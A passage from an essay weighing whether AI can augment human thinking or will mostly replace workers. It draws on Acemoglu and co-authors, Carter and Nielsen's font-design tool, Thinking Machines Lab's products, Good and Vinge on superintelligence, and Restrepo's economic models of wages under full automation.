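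*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) reports that labour's share of value added in US manufacturing fell from 74% to 46% between 1981 and 2016. By the arithmetic above, value added per worker had to rise by about 61% to keep average pay level. In the whole economy, labour's share fell from 58% to 52%, which required a rise of only about 12%.

They attribute much of the decline to automation, but also ask why two centuries of automation have not pushed labour's share towards zero. The share rose during the first eight decades of the 20th century, and it is higher in rich, heavily automated countries than in poor ones. Their main explanation is new work. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. However, new work can come late and go to people other than the workers who were displaced.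 The earnings of British weavers fell by two-thirds in the early 19th century, long before railways and offices raised wages. Since 1980, much of the new work in the United States has been professional or managerial, which has helped few displaced factory and clerical workers.

Acemoglu and his co-authors call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They illustrate this with three imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance:

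- An "automator" tells an untrained person with a screwdriver what to do at each step, so airlines no longer have to pay for a mechanic's training.
- An "assistant" suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, who can then tackle harder faults. It also helps novices do work that once needed a veteran, so veterans may earn less.
- "Liftoff" teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field with almost no existing workers to undercut.

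Only Liftoff counts as unambiguously pro-worker. By Engelbart's definition, however, the assistant is a clear case of augmentation, because it lets mechanics solve problems they could not solve before. A technology can also be pro-worker without augmenting people. Computer networks, for example, created skilled work for electricians but did not make anyone better at thinking. Since a tool can augment people and still lower the wages of some of them, evidence about wages is only indirect evidence about augmentation.

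### Why companies might neglect augmentation

In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, a July 2026 essay that Huxiu (2026) carried in Chinese translation, Acemoglu argues that human and artificial intelligence are too different for AI that imitates people to make sense. People learn from a few examples, by guessing, experimenting and watching each other, while AI models find patterns in huge amounts of data. He thinks each should supply what the other lacks, as Steve Jobs's sense of design complemented Steve Wozniak's engineering at Apple.

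Difference alone doesn't make two things complementary. Farmers replaced horses with tractors, though the two are very different. Complementarity requires that people stay better at some part of the work, and Acemoglu's evidence for this is largely a list of AI's current weaknesses, such as its inability to learn by trial and error in real time. He acknowledges that models have improved much faster than he expected. Acemoglu and colleagues also argue that an automatic surgeon has to be nearly flawless, while a stethoscope only has to help the doctor. That is a good reason to use unreliable AI as a collaborator, but it weakens as AI becomes more reliable.

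Acemoglu's argument about incentives would apply even if AI overcame its current weaknesses. He names four causes of the focus on automation: the large technology companies' existing business of selling software and advertising, their power to keep newcomers out, a fixation on superhuman machines, and a low opinion of human skill among the industry's leaders. Employers can also profit from automation that reduces output. Suppose a team with rare knowledge produces $100 of output and can bargain for $60, which leaves the owner $40. A machine lets ordinary workers produce $90, after the machine's cost, for $40 in wages. Output falls by $10, but the owner now keeps $50. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

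Acemoglu and his co-authors doubt that AGI is near, but they also describe how the goal of AGI can crowd out augmentation even if nobody achieves it. A company that expects machines to do everything within a few years has little reason to spend those years developing tools for its staff.

There is little evidence on how much augmentation is missing. Acemoglu and colleagues call their judgement that companies are neglecting pro-worker AI informal and based on anecdote. In the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version of their paper, they write that market failures "may lead to underinvestment", whereas the Brookings text leaves out the "may".

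They also concede that pro-worker AI is "not a fundamentally distinct technology". They compare an assistant that guides cleaners with disabilities through their tasks with the app that Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers, and guess that the two differ little technically. If so, the conflict they describe is over money and motives, because the same research could serve both aims and its funders would decide which one.

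### AGI as the field's north star

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), 16 researchers from universities, companies and non-profit organisations, argued against AGI as a research goal at a leading machine-learning conference. Their paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, lists six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. For example, researchers wrongly assume that they agree on what the term means, and its vagueness makes bad experiments harder to refute. People also present value judgements as technical matters, and the field leaves out other disciplines and communities.

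The other two traps, the goal lottery and generality debt, have the most to do with augmentation. In a goal lottery, incentives or luck lead a field to adopt a goal without enough scientific, engineering or social merit to justify it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point to OpenAI's definition of AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and to the pursuit of top benchmark scores. Their historical example is deep learning, the method behind today's AI, which most researchers neglected for decades while the industry invested heavily in expert systems.

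Generality debt means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for. A laboratory can train a general model without deciding who will use it or what those people should become better at. Someone designing an aid for patent examiners has to decide both at the start. If these decisions come later, the easiest product to build on the model may be one that does the examiner's job.

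Blili-Hamelin and colleagues prefer many specific goals, but if the field needs one unifying goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. They don't measure how much work on augmentation the pursuit of AGI has displaced. Their own example of deep learning, which recovered once it worked well enough, suggests that such losses can be temporary. Augmentation could recover in the same way if people still needed it by then.

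### Automation that augments someone else

London taxi drivers used to study for three or four years to memorise the city's streets. Phones now give anyone directions, and taxi drivers' wages have fallen. But millions of people who could drive but did not know the streets can now work as drivers. *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) uses this case to argue that one worker's automation is another's augmentation. *Do we want less automation?* (2023), by the same economists, says that automation and augmentation "are not polar opposites".

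Their model has two tasks, a skilled one such as navigating and an ordinary one such as driving, and each finished job needs both. In an example that meets the model's conditions, a skilled worker spends an hour on each task and earns $100. Two unskilled workers cannot do the skilled task well enough to get hired, so each earns $80 elsewhere. Once AI takes over the skilled task, any of the three can spend both hours on the ordinary task and produce $160 of output, of which $72 pays for the AI. If employers compete for workers, all three earn $88. The skilled worker loses $12, the others gain $8 each, and total pay rises from $260 to $264. If there were no unskilled workers to bring in, the only effect on pay would be the skilled worker's loss, which is the Turing Trap.

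This is a strong objection to judging a research project by whether it copies something people do, because a project that aims to automate a rare skill can augment far more people than it harms. The argument is a weaker defence of general AI. The gain in the model depends on machines leaving the ordinary task to people, and a laboratory that aims at general AI intends to automate both tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that ride-hailing apps opened taxi driving to millions, but add that self-driving taxis could end that work for the same drivers.

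In a 2026 reply to Acemoglu and his co-authors, Gans also objects to their definition. Skills usually command high pay because they are scarce, so a technology that spreads a skill tends to lower its pay. Universal education did this to reading and writing, yet hardly anyone calls schools bad for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues could answer that they call such technologies ambiguous rather than harmful. But Gans's example shows why pay is a poor test of augmentation, since a population that can read is better at understanding problems even if literacy now commands lower pay.

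### Whether employers want augmented people

Another objection is that augmentation would have lost even if nobody had tried to build general AI. *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision*, a post on the blog Macroresilience, starts from the computer scientist Alan Kay's remark that Engelbart was trying to make a violin, and most people don't want to learn the violin. That explains why consumers chose easier computers, but professionals might be expected to put in the practice. The post argues that employers pay for the performance of the whole system, and the cheapest way to improve it is often to make the machine smarter and the operator less skilled. Investment banks, where the blogger had worked in derivatives trading, built their traders' know-how into software for this reason. Less skilled staff are also easier to replace.

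On this account, Engelbart's vision suffered from a lack of customers, and changing AI researchers' goals would not help much. Acemoglu's group would accept most of this description but dispute that the pattern reflects efficiency, since an owner can profit from replaceable staff even when total output falls. The blogger's argument also fits established products better than new ones. Nobody used the title "data scientist" until 2008, and by 2024 about 246,000 Americans had the job, at a median salary of $113,000. Employers hired data scientists because the products needed expertise that no machine could supply.

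The blogger also replies that operators who seldom use their skills are badly prepared when the machine fails, so a deskilled system can perform well for years and then fail disastrously. A reader commented that engineers could add backups, such as a system that stops a faulty self-driving car and turns on its hazard lights. The blogger answered that this would mean automating every possible emergency, which nobody had managed. The economic value of skilled operators therefore depends on how often machines fail in ways that other machines cannot handle, and better AI should make such failures rarer.

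### Whether anyone can choose the direction

All these arguments for redirecting AI assume that people can choose its direction. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that works towards automating the whole economy, deny this. *The future of AI is already written* compares humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

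Their evidence is that technologies tend to appear soon after they become possible. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, bureaucracies and street grids. They also expect full automation by AI to outcompete systems that need a person in nearly every job, because those systems can grow only as fast as the supply of people. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, while a company can build a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

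The historical evidence is not enough to support their argument. Simultaneous invention shows that a discovery rarely depends on one inventor, but it does not show how much money a society will put into one feasible technology rather than another. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, gives a counterexample from the same part of the world. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, even though handcarts would have worked without draught animals.

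Societies have also held technologies back. Barnett and his co-authors argue that nuclear power in the United States and human cloning were easy to give up, because other fuels could replace nuclear power and cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. Restrictions on technologies with quick and large benefits have fared worse. British engineers' designs reached Europe and America despite a ban on exporting machinery, and American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Drago objects that the theory is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say that an abandoned technology offered no decisive advantage. This is a fair criticism of the theory as a law of history, but the theory still fits these cases well as a rule of thumb, and it suggests that a ban on highly autonomous AI would be hard to sustain.

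However, supporters of augmentation can succeed without a ban if their own technology becomes good enough to compete. Renewable energy is a better comparison, since governments subsidised it for years while it was uneconomic and it now competes with fossil fuels on cost. The American Moon programme likewise produced technology decades before markets would have paid for it. Modern AI also received this kind of help, since OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors did not expect a return. Drago's examples show that people can change which technologies mature first, which is enough for Acemoglu and Brynjolfsson's purposes.

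Renewable energy had an advantage that augmentation lacks, because a solar panel makes the same electricity as a coal plant and has become cheaper, while a person cannot be mass-produced. Where customers want only a clean room, the argument about a thousand robots is hard to answer. It has less force where customers' own understanding is part of what they want, as when someone learns a language or decides whether to have an operation. Drago adds that the choice may not stay open, because the market for tools that keep people employable will shrink if automation removes enough of their incomes. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, observes more generally that the Mechanize argument leaves out the possibility that humanity will become better at acting together.

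A narrower doubt is whether governments could recognise the right direction if they were free to choose it. AEI's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026) takes up Gans's critique and adds that the effects of technology on jobs depend on millions of business decisions that no plan can foresee. The cleaning assistant and the Amazon app support this objection, since an inspector who saw only the software could hardly tell which was which. Brynjolfsson anticipated the problem and prefers broad measures, such as support for training and equal taxes on labour and capital, because they leave companies to discover which tools augment people. These measures would help most where a worker and a machine cost about the same. If a machine eventually does a job at a tenth of the worker's cost, closing a 17-point gap between tax rates will not save the job.

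## The view that general AI is the best means of augmentation

Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu fear that AI built to match people will mostly replace them. Many AI developers expect it to mostly augment people instead, because a system that can do more things can help with more things. On this view, a laboratory that wants to augment people should build the most general AI it can and give people a good way to work with it.

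### Why generality helps

The simplest argument is that a general system could do more of the work. Preparation took up 85% of Licklider's thinking time. A tool that did half of it would have let him do about 1.7 times as much real thinking in the same hours. A tool that did nine-tenths would have let him do 4.3 times as much, and one that did all of it 6.7 times. Automating the final tenth therefore adds more than automating the first half. Narrow tools tend to leave that tenth undone, because somebody still has to choose between them and convert one tool's output into another's input. A general system could do those jobs too.

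An assistant also has to work out what its user wants, which takes knowledge from well outside the task. A lawyer who asks for a friendlier version of a clause wants warmer wording that still binds the other side and doesn't reopen a point settled last month. A program with knowledge of only contract law or only prose style will get this wrong.

Generality also serves people whose work is too unusual to attract a dedicated product. Nobody is likely to build software for historians of medieval Icelandic law, but a general model can help them read the texts and check the dates. *Inkling* (2026) gives a similar reason for training a model broadly. It introduces the first open-weights model, one that anyone can download and modify, from Thinking Machines Lab, a company that wants to build AI that works with people. The company trained the model broadly because users work in very different ways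 and need models that can adapt to them.

The weakness of the coverage argument is that it gives no reason for the AI to do only the preparation. A system general enough to do all the preparation that took up 85% of Licklider's thinking time could probably do some of the other 15% too, and he would then have to decide which parts of thinking to keep for himself.

### The font tool

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* is the first well-developed proposal for combining the two aims. In it, Carter and Nielsen named the combined field "artificial intelligence augmentation". Their main example is a font-design tool that uses a narrow model, but the method applies widely.

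The tool treats each glyph, the drawn shape of a character, as an image of 64 by 64 pixels, which takes 4,096 numbers to describe directly. It uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to represent its training examples with far fewer numbers. This network converts 40 numbers, called latent variables, into all 4,096 pixel values. It was trained on more than 50,000 fonts from the open web until it could closely reproduce any font in the collection from some choice of 40 numbers. Because 40 numbers cannot record every pixel separately, the network has to learn regularities in how fonts vary, which also lets it draw realistic fonts that were not in the collection.

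None of the 40 numbers is labelled "boldness", so the program finds it by averaging the latent variables of some bold fonts, doing the same for some ordinary fonts, and subtracting the ordinary average from the bold one. The result is the "bolding vector". In a toy version with two latent variables, a bold average of (3, 5) and an ordinary average of (1, 4) give a bolding vector of (2, 1). Adding half of it to a font at (0, 2) gives (1, 2.5), a somewhat bolder font. Adding more makes the font heavier, and subtracting makes it lighter. The real program uses a slightly more complicated form of addition.

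The font tool bolds letters better than a program that only adds pixels around the edges, which would soon fill in the enclosed space at the top of a capital A. The tool lowers the crossbar and thickens the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones, which keeps the space open and the letter legible. The model learned this rule from professional fonts, whose designers follow it. It also makes plenty of mistakes. Many of its fonts lack the tail on the Q, and heavy bolding roughens the edges and makes the serifs start to disappear.

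This tool gives designers an operation, such as bolding, that they can apply to a font they have just drawn, stop halfway, or reverse, whereas a system that only answered requests would return one bold font. Designers can also make their own operations. For example, dragging five to ten fonts without serifs into one box and five to ten with serifs into another creates a control for the degree of serif. After some practice, a designer can think in terms such as "the same font with half the serifs" and test the idea immediately.

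Carter and Nielsen find the same pattern in a 2016 program by Zhu and colleagues, who trained a model on 50,000 shoe photographs from the retailer Zappos. As the user sketches, the program searches for an image that fits the new strokes while staying close to the current one. Filling in the sole, for example, makes the whole shoe narrower and sleeker. Most people describe shoes in terms like "size 11, black". This program gives them practice in thinking about a shoe's shape and seeing the consequences of changing it.

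The essay relies on demonstrations and does not test whether users think differently afterwards. The most useful knowledge also stays in the model. The tool gives designers a new operation, but they can move the slider and get a good A without learning why the crossbar dropped. Carter and Nielsen acknowledge that the principle behind the change is only implicit, and want future interfaces to make such principles explicit. Users can also adopt a model's errors without noticing. In some face models, adding a smile made faces look more feminine, because more of the women in the training pictures were smiling.

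### The hoped-for loop

Carter and Nielsen hoped that better tools for thought would help people build better AI, which would help invent still better tools. The outcome would be "a Singularity in humanity's range of thought" rather than in machines. They called this extremely speculative and said their examples contributed to AI research at most indirectly.

One of their historical examples shows how the human half of the loop might work. At a workshop in 1948, Julian Schwinger and Richard Feynman presented different ways of calculating how light and matter interact. Schwinger's conventional algebra won immediate acclaim, while Feynman's diagrams confused the audience. The two methods were mathematically equivalent, but physicists gradually found the diagrams more powerful, and Schwinger's own students were rumoured to use them in secret. A new way of representing a problem can therefore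 help people even when they know no more about the problem than their colleagues do. Learning it can take years, so a tool that everyone finds easy at first may not be changing how they think.

The loop needs people to keep contributing to AI research. If machines could do that research faster alone, they would carry on without people. Carter and Nielsen's claim that changing how one thinks has value of its own would still hold. In storytelling, for example, the benefit often lies in making the story and in the relationships that form along the way. This is a good reason to keep making augmentation tools. Schools and hobbyists might still pay for them, but employers who cared only about output would not.

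### From sliders to the text box

Carter and Nielsen expected better techniques to replace vectors like the one for bolding, but they expected interfaces with similar operations to survive. So far, the most popular products work differently. Image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, which spread in 2022, turn written descriptions into pictures. They are far more general, since one model can draw fonts, faces and landscapes. But someone who wants slightly heavier letters often has to type a request and look through new pictures, which may differ in other ways too. Researchers still use the subtraction method on language models. They average a model's internal activity on each of two contrasting sets of text and use the difference between the averages to steer its output.

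In BetaKit's *Thinking outside the text box*, Daniel Wigdor, who runs the Toronto venture studio AXL, says the way people use AI "has barely moved". AXL put C$700,000 into Liquid Interactive, a start-up whose photo app can combine pictures of one place into a scene users can rotate, or split an object into parts they can explore. The app was still in beta testing when it was announced in July 2026. Co-founder Sasha Ivanov argues that easier generation makes human judgement more valuable. The article also cites a 2026 Future Skills Centre report, which found that AI may reduce demand for entry-level and freelance creative work.

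General models can now build interfaces, which helps Carter and Nielsen's case. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) shows the company's model writing a city simulator in which the user grows a city from a single road while managing power and budgets. Carter and Nielsen needed specialists to make one font tool, whereas a teacher who wants sliders that show how interest rates affect a mortgage can now ask a model for them. This may be the best argument that generality serves cognitive transformation, because one model can supply tools for thinking about almost any subject. However, users still have to ask for the tool, and it is easier to ask for the answer.

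### Superintelligence as a partner

Some recent proposals extend the argument to superintelligence. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that laboratories should stop aiming for AI that improves itself without people. They want AI that does AI research with people, from choosing the problem to analysing the errors, which they call "co-improvement". They use "co-superintelligence" to mean that both people and machines end up with abilities beyond their present ones.

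Models became good at coding after laboratories put a lot of effort into it, so Weston and Foerster propose training them directly for research collaboration too, with benchmarks and data for it. They expect collaboration to be faster than full automation, because people and AI are currently good at different things. They also expect it to be safer, because people can steer the work at each step. For example, people working with a system that was superhuman at machine-learning theory might be able to develop AI with provable safety.

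The argument that this route is faster holds only for a time, because Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to surpass people "in all task metrics, and by a large margin" in the long run. They also expect a successful programme to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself, the same result as the approach they reject. Yet they envisage a world in which people are always necessary to decisions. If machines are better at every task, people can remain necessary only because somebody insists on it, or because the decisions concern what people want. These may be good reasons to keep people involved, but they are political and moral, and a competitor who ignores them could move faster. The paper proposes a research programme and reports no experiments.

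Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, also expects AI to amplify people, but his reason is that workplaces change slowly. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, he notes that factory owners gained little from simply replacing their steam engines with electric generators. The gains took 40 years to arrive, after engineers had rearranged factories around power that could go wherever workers needed it. Narayanan expects a similar reorganisation around AI to take decades, and advises people to develop complementary skills such as taste and judgement. He limits the claim to a world without a sharp break, such as AI that rapidly improves itself, so it is less reassuring about the system that Weston and Foerster expect at the end.

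In *Personal Superintelligence*, a public letter of July 2025, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that everyone should have a superintelligence that knows them deeply and helps them achieve their own goals. He contrasted this aim with that of others in the industry who, he wrote, want to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity to "live on a dole of its output". He predicted that glasses that see and hear what their wearer does would become people's main computing devices.

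Meta has sold camera glasses since 2021, and in September 2025 it added a model with a display in the lens. Wearers can ask about what they see or have speech translated. These features are useful, but they fall far short of an assistant that understands its owner's ambitions. Knowing users deeply would also help Meta sell advertising, its main source of revenue. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI in most countries to help choose the posts and advertisements they see.

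The contrast in the letter is also less sharp than it looks. Distributing superintelligence widely changes who directs it, but a system capable enough to help with any ambition is capable enough to do most jobs, and employers would have it too. Personal superintelligence would give an accountant more power to pursue her own projects, but it would also reduce her clients' need for an accountant.

### Companies that promise collaboration

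Mira Murati, a former OpenAI executive, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. According to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*, the company raised $2 billion that July at a valuation of $12 billion. Its mission is to build AI that "extends human will and judgment".

In *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, Thinking Machines accepts that AI can advance quickly without people in chess and mathematics, where the goal is easy to state and nothing relevant is hidden, but argues that elsewhere human participation makes AI more capable. It draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that central planning fails, however clever the planners are, because the relevant knowledge is scattered. Shopkeepers, for example, know things about their customers that they have never written down, and this knowledge changes all the time. The company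 expects a single central AI to fail for the same reason.

This is probably the strongest corporate case for compatibility, because it gives a reason why more intelligence would not make people unnecessary. But some knowledge is private only because nobody has recorded it. An assistant that watches and listens to a shopkeeper all day would collect the knowledge that protects the shopkeeper's role. The company answers that organisations should own models adapted to their own knowledge. Ownership protects a shop from the AI laboratory, but it does little for the shop's employees, whose know-how may now belong to their employer. Brynjolfsson's argument about bargaining power still applies to them.

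The company's most original work is on interfaces. Most chat models take in nothing new while answering. The system in Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models*, a May 2026 research preview, alternates between taking in 200 milliseconds of sound, video or text and producing 200 milliseconds of output. It can therefore correct a speaker's pronunciation mid-sentence or count push-ups aloud as they happen. It hands longer tasks to a second model that works in the background while the conversation continues.

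On one benchmark, it took 0.40 seconds to respond, compared with 0.57 seconds for the fastest rival. On a test of intelligence and instruction-following in spoken conversation, it scored 43.4%, above the other fast models but below the 48.5% of a slower OpenAI model that reasons before replying. These tests mostly use recorded audio or video, so they measure whether the system responds well at the right time, not whether people do better work with it.

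Thinking Machines claims that scaling up a model built this way makes it both smarter and a better collaborator. But according to the company's preview, its larger models were too slow for live conversation, which complicates the claim. The preview also quotes another developer's documentation, which says a new model's benefits were less clear in hands-on use than when it ran by itself for long periods. Thinking Machines blames interfaces that leave no room for people. This is plausible, but the observation fits equally well with the idea that strong models need less help. *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* reported in May that the system was still being tested and that the company expected to release it later in the year.

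By November 2026, Thinking Machines had also released Tinker, a service for customising models, and the first Inkling model. In *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026), the company offered $100,000 grants for research on interaction and complained that the field had put intelligence and autonomy first. Yet the company's newest model, Inkling 2 Small, improved most in "long-horizon autonomous work", after training on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. The Tribune reported that the model lacked audio and was not fully optimised for conversation.

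The company can reasonably reply that a good AI collaborator needs a capable underlying model, as the interaction system does. Customers also judge models by their scores on autonomous tasks, so even a company with this mission has a reason to pursue high scores. The episode supports the idea that one research effort can serve both aims, but it also shows how easily work on the measurable aim can advance faster than work on the other.

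A company can already raise money by promising augmentation before it has a product. *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers* (Johnivan, 2026) reported that Humans&, a new laboratory that presents its technology as centred on people, had raised $480 million at a valuation of about $4.48 billion before releasing anything to the public. Investors may simply have trusted the founders. Still, a company that promises to help workers faces less public hostility than one that promises to replace them, and it can sell the same model under either promise.

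### Telling augmentation from delegation

A manager can get more done by having a consultant or an AI agent write a report for her, though she may understand the subject no better than before. That can be a good arrangement, and Engelbart's idea of augmentation leaves room for automating parts of a task. But calling it augmentation is misleading when the machine does the whole task and the seller implies that the customer's own thinking has improved.

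One useful way to tell augmentation from delegation is to look at who changes the goal as the work goes on. The first instruction is less informative, because everyone who delegates gives one. Someone sketching a shoe in a design program may discover halfway through that they want a higher heel, and can change it at once. Someone who sees only the finished shoe can accept it, reject it or start again.

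Krakauer's question of what users can do without the tool is useful here too, provided the comparison is with what they could do before they had it. Suppose a designer who has used the font tool for a year draws a bold A by hand. If she keeps the space at the top open, she has learned the principle. If she thickens every edge, she has not learned it, and the tool has not changed how she thinks, though it may still be a good tool. Researchers have begun to measure such effects in students and doctors.

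The two tests can give different results. Drivers with satellite navigation choose their destination and can change it, but many never learn the roads. Trainees who follow a tutoring program choose few of their goals but may finish with new skills. The first test applies to a promise to extend human will, but only the second can check Zuckerberg's hope that people will "grow to become the person you aspire to be".

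In an article from MIT, Pattie Maes, who argued for software agents in the 1990s, criticises AI developers for concentrating on more powerful models without considering what happens when people rely on them all day. Her group designs and tests systems that support memory, learning and critical thinking. Thinking Machines says that a laboratory alone cannot measure such effects, and that each organisation has to assess whether AI sharpens its judgement. To find out, an employer would have to take the tool away from some staff for a while, and few have a reason to do so while the work is getting done.

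## The view that augmentation is a temporary stage

Weston and Foerster expect machines to surpass people at every task but still hope to keep people in the work. Other writers expect the same but do not share this hope. They think augmentation and general AI are compatible as long as machines have gaps that people can fill, and AI research aims to close those gaps. Licklider allowed for this when he called the human-computer partnership he proposed an interim, and later writers asked what would end it.

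### Good and Vinge

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the argument its standard form. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good expected the result to be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought people would then never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

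Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 1959 he had written that once machines designed machines, people would no longer need to work, and that the result could be utopia or extermination.

Carter and Nielsen hope for a loop in which better tools help people build better AI. Good's loop is similar, except that machines do the building without people. Good did not show that each improvement would be as easy as the last, so his loop might slow down. But augmentation would be temporary even without an intelligence explosion if a machine could design machines better alone than with a person's help.

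Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought augmentation could bring about the same upheaval by itself. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) uses "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence starts to drive progress and existing ways of predicting the future stop working. Vinge expected it between 2005 and 2030. He thought computers might become superhuman, but so might people closely linked to them, and he called the second route "a much easier road to the achievement of superhumanity than pure AI". He argued that evolution has already solved the hardest problems in people, and that building on a working mind should be easier than first finding out how minds work.

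Vinge's suggested projects were modest, and included chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and decision-support programs that took guidance from users as well as giving it. He did not want less money for AI, since each field would often find uses for the other's results. He therefore saw no technical conflict between the two aims, and he thought both would end the human era.

Vinge had hoped that augmentation would prove safer, but decided he couldn't claim that. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also thought that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one shaped by humans' evolutionary history of deadly competition.

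Vinge's guess that augmentation would be the easier route to superhuman intelligence has held up poorly so far. The internet and the smartphone gave people far better access to information, but machines have improved quickly and people have not. The bottleneck argument starts from the fact that people remain about as fast at reading, remembering and judging as they were in 1993.

### The remaining hour

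Suppose a job takes a person ten hours. A machine can do nine hours of it, and only a person can do the last one. If the machine does its part 100 times faster, that part takes 0.09 hours and the whole job takes 1.09 hours. The person now accounts for 92% of the time. An infinitely fast machine would save only about five more minutes.

Under Amdahl's law in computer science, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the speed of the whole. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had applied the law to jobs.

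We can't infer from the law what happens to the person. They may become scarce and valuable, since each hour of their time now completes a job that used to take ten. Amodei also mentioned the Jevons paradox, the 19th-century observation that more efficient use of a resource can increase demand for it. Here customers would have to want ten times as many jobs to give the same people as many hours of work as before. Demand for software might well grow that much if it became cheap, but demand for tax returns probably would not.

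The other possibility is that the person becomes the obvious part of the process to remove. The table assumes that, after further research, the machine could do the last hour's work as fast as the rest.

| Speed of machine | Time with the person | Person's share of the time | Time saved by removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 5.5 hours | 18% | 9% |
| 10 times faster | 1.9 hours | 53% | 47% |
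| 100 times faster | 1.09 hours | 92% | 91% |

When the machine is only twice as fast, removing the person makes little difference, and a company gains more by improving the machine. When it is 100 times as fast, removing the person is the only improvement still worth making. So both readings are true of the same person at once, because the scarcer and better paid the last hour is, the more a rival can earn by automating it. Barnett and colleagues reason this way when they predict that AI will augment workers in the short run, because its abilities are limited, and replace them in the long run.

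### What decides the person's value

Restrepo (2025), who developed the task model with Acemoglu, works out in *We Won't be Missed* what happens if machines eventually take over the last hour of work too. He assumes that computers can do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. His tentative examples of bottleneck work are energy, logistics and science, and his examples of supplementary work are crafts, hospitality and the work of academic economists.

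He proves that machines end up doing all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human. People still earn wages, because using a person frees computing power for something else. But nobody will pay a person more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. Before machines can do the last bottleneck task, the people who do it can earn far more than that cost, but this premium disappears once machines can do it.

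The usual reply is comparative advantage, the principle that a worse worker still has a job as long as the better one has something more valuable to do. The economics blogger Noah Smith gives an example in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. A unit of computing power produces $1,000 of value in an hour's appointment as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. The same unit would produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, so it goes to engineering and the human sees the patient, even though the computer would produce five times as much value as a doctor.

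Smith's example also illustrates Restrepo's ceiling on pay. If a human appointment became worth more than $400, the machine's appointment, which is five times as good, would be worth more than $2,000, and the computing power would move into medicine. The doctor keeps her job, but the value of the computing power in its next best use limits her pay.

Smith argues that this limit rises indefinitely because a richer society finds ever more valuable uses for AI, while Restrepo finds that it settles at a constant. Once machines do all the bottleneck work, doubling the computing power roughly doubles output, so each unit of computing power earns about what it did before. Restrepo also explains why people and machines don't specialise, as textbook trade theory suggests they would. If machines did one set of essential tasks and people another, the machines' output would grow while the people's stayed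 fixed, and the growing shortage of what people produce would make it worth using computing power for their tasks too.

Restrepo's second model, in which machines also do science, gives Smith some support. Suppose computing power grows 20% a year, and new ideas get harder to find at a rate that makes technology grow half as fast, at 10% a year. Output then grows 30% a year. In Restrepo's equations, wages rise with technology, so they also grow 10% a year. Workers would get richer quickly while their share of income shrank towards zero.

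Both economists' optimistic conclusions depend on people having access to enough land and energy. Restrepo shows that total wages cannot fall below their level in an economy without AI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. But the zone would need land and energy, and would have to outbid data centres for them. Smith gives the example of horses, which lost out when the land under their stables became more valuable for other uses, and he wants legal limits on how much energy and land AI can take.

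Restrepo's comparison also starts from an economy with no AI. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, object that workers already live with partial automation and may not gain from the rest of it. A guarantee about the total change since before AI would be little comfort to a worker whose pay fell by three-quarters when the last task was automated. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, conclude that wages collapse if there is a limit to the complexity of human tasks and machines reach it. If there is no limit, and enough of the work is very complex, wages may rise forever.

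The dispute therefore depends largely on whether machines will remain unable to do some essential task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers physical work, and shows that people keep a role even with unlimited computing power if machines can never do some essential physical task. That is a demanding condition, but when computing power is limited, it is enough that the task takes machines a great deal of it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes checking the machines' work as the essential task, and concludes that people "will indeed be missed". But checking that people do only because they don't trust the machines, as when some programmers review the work of coding agents, is also temporary. People will keep checking if the law or customers require a person who can be held accountable.

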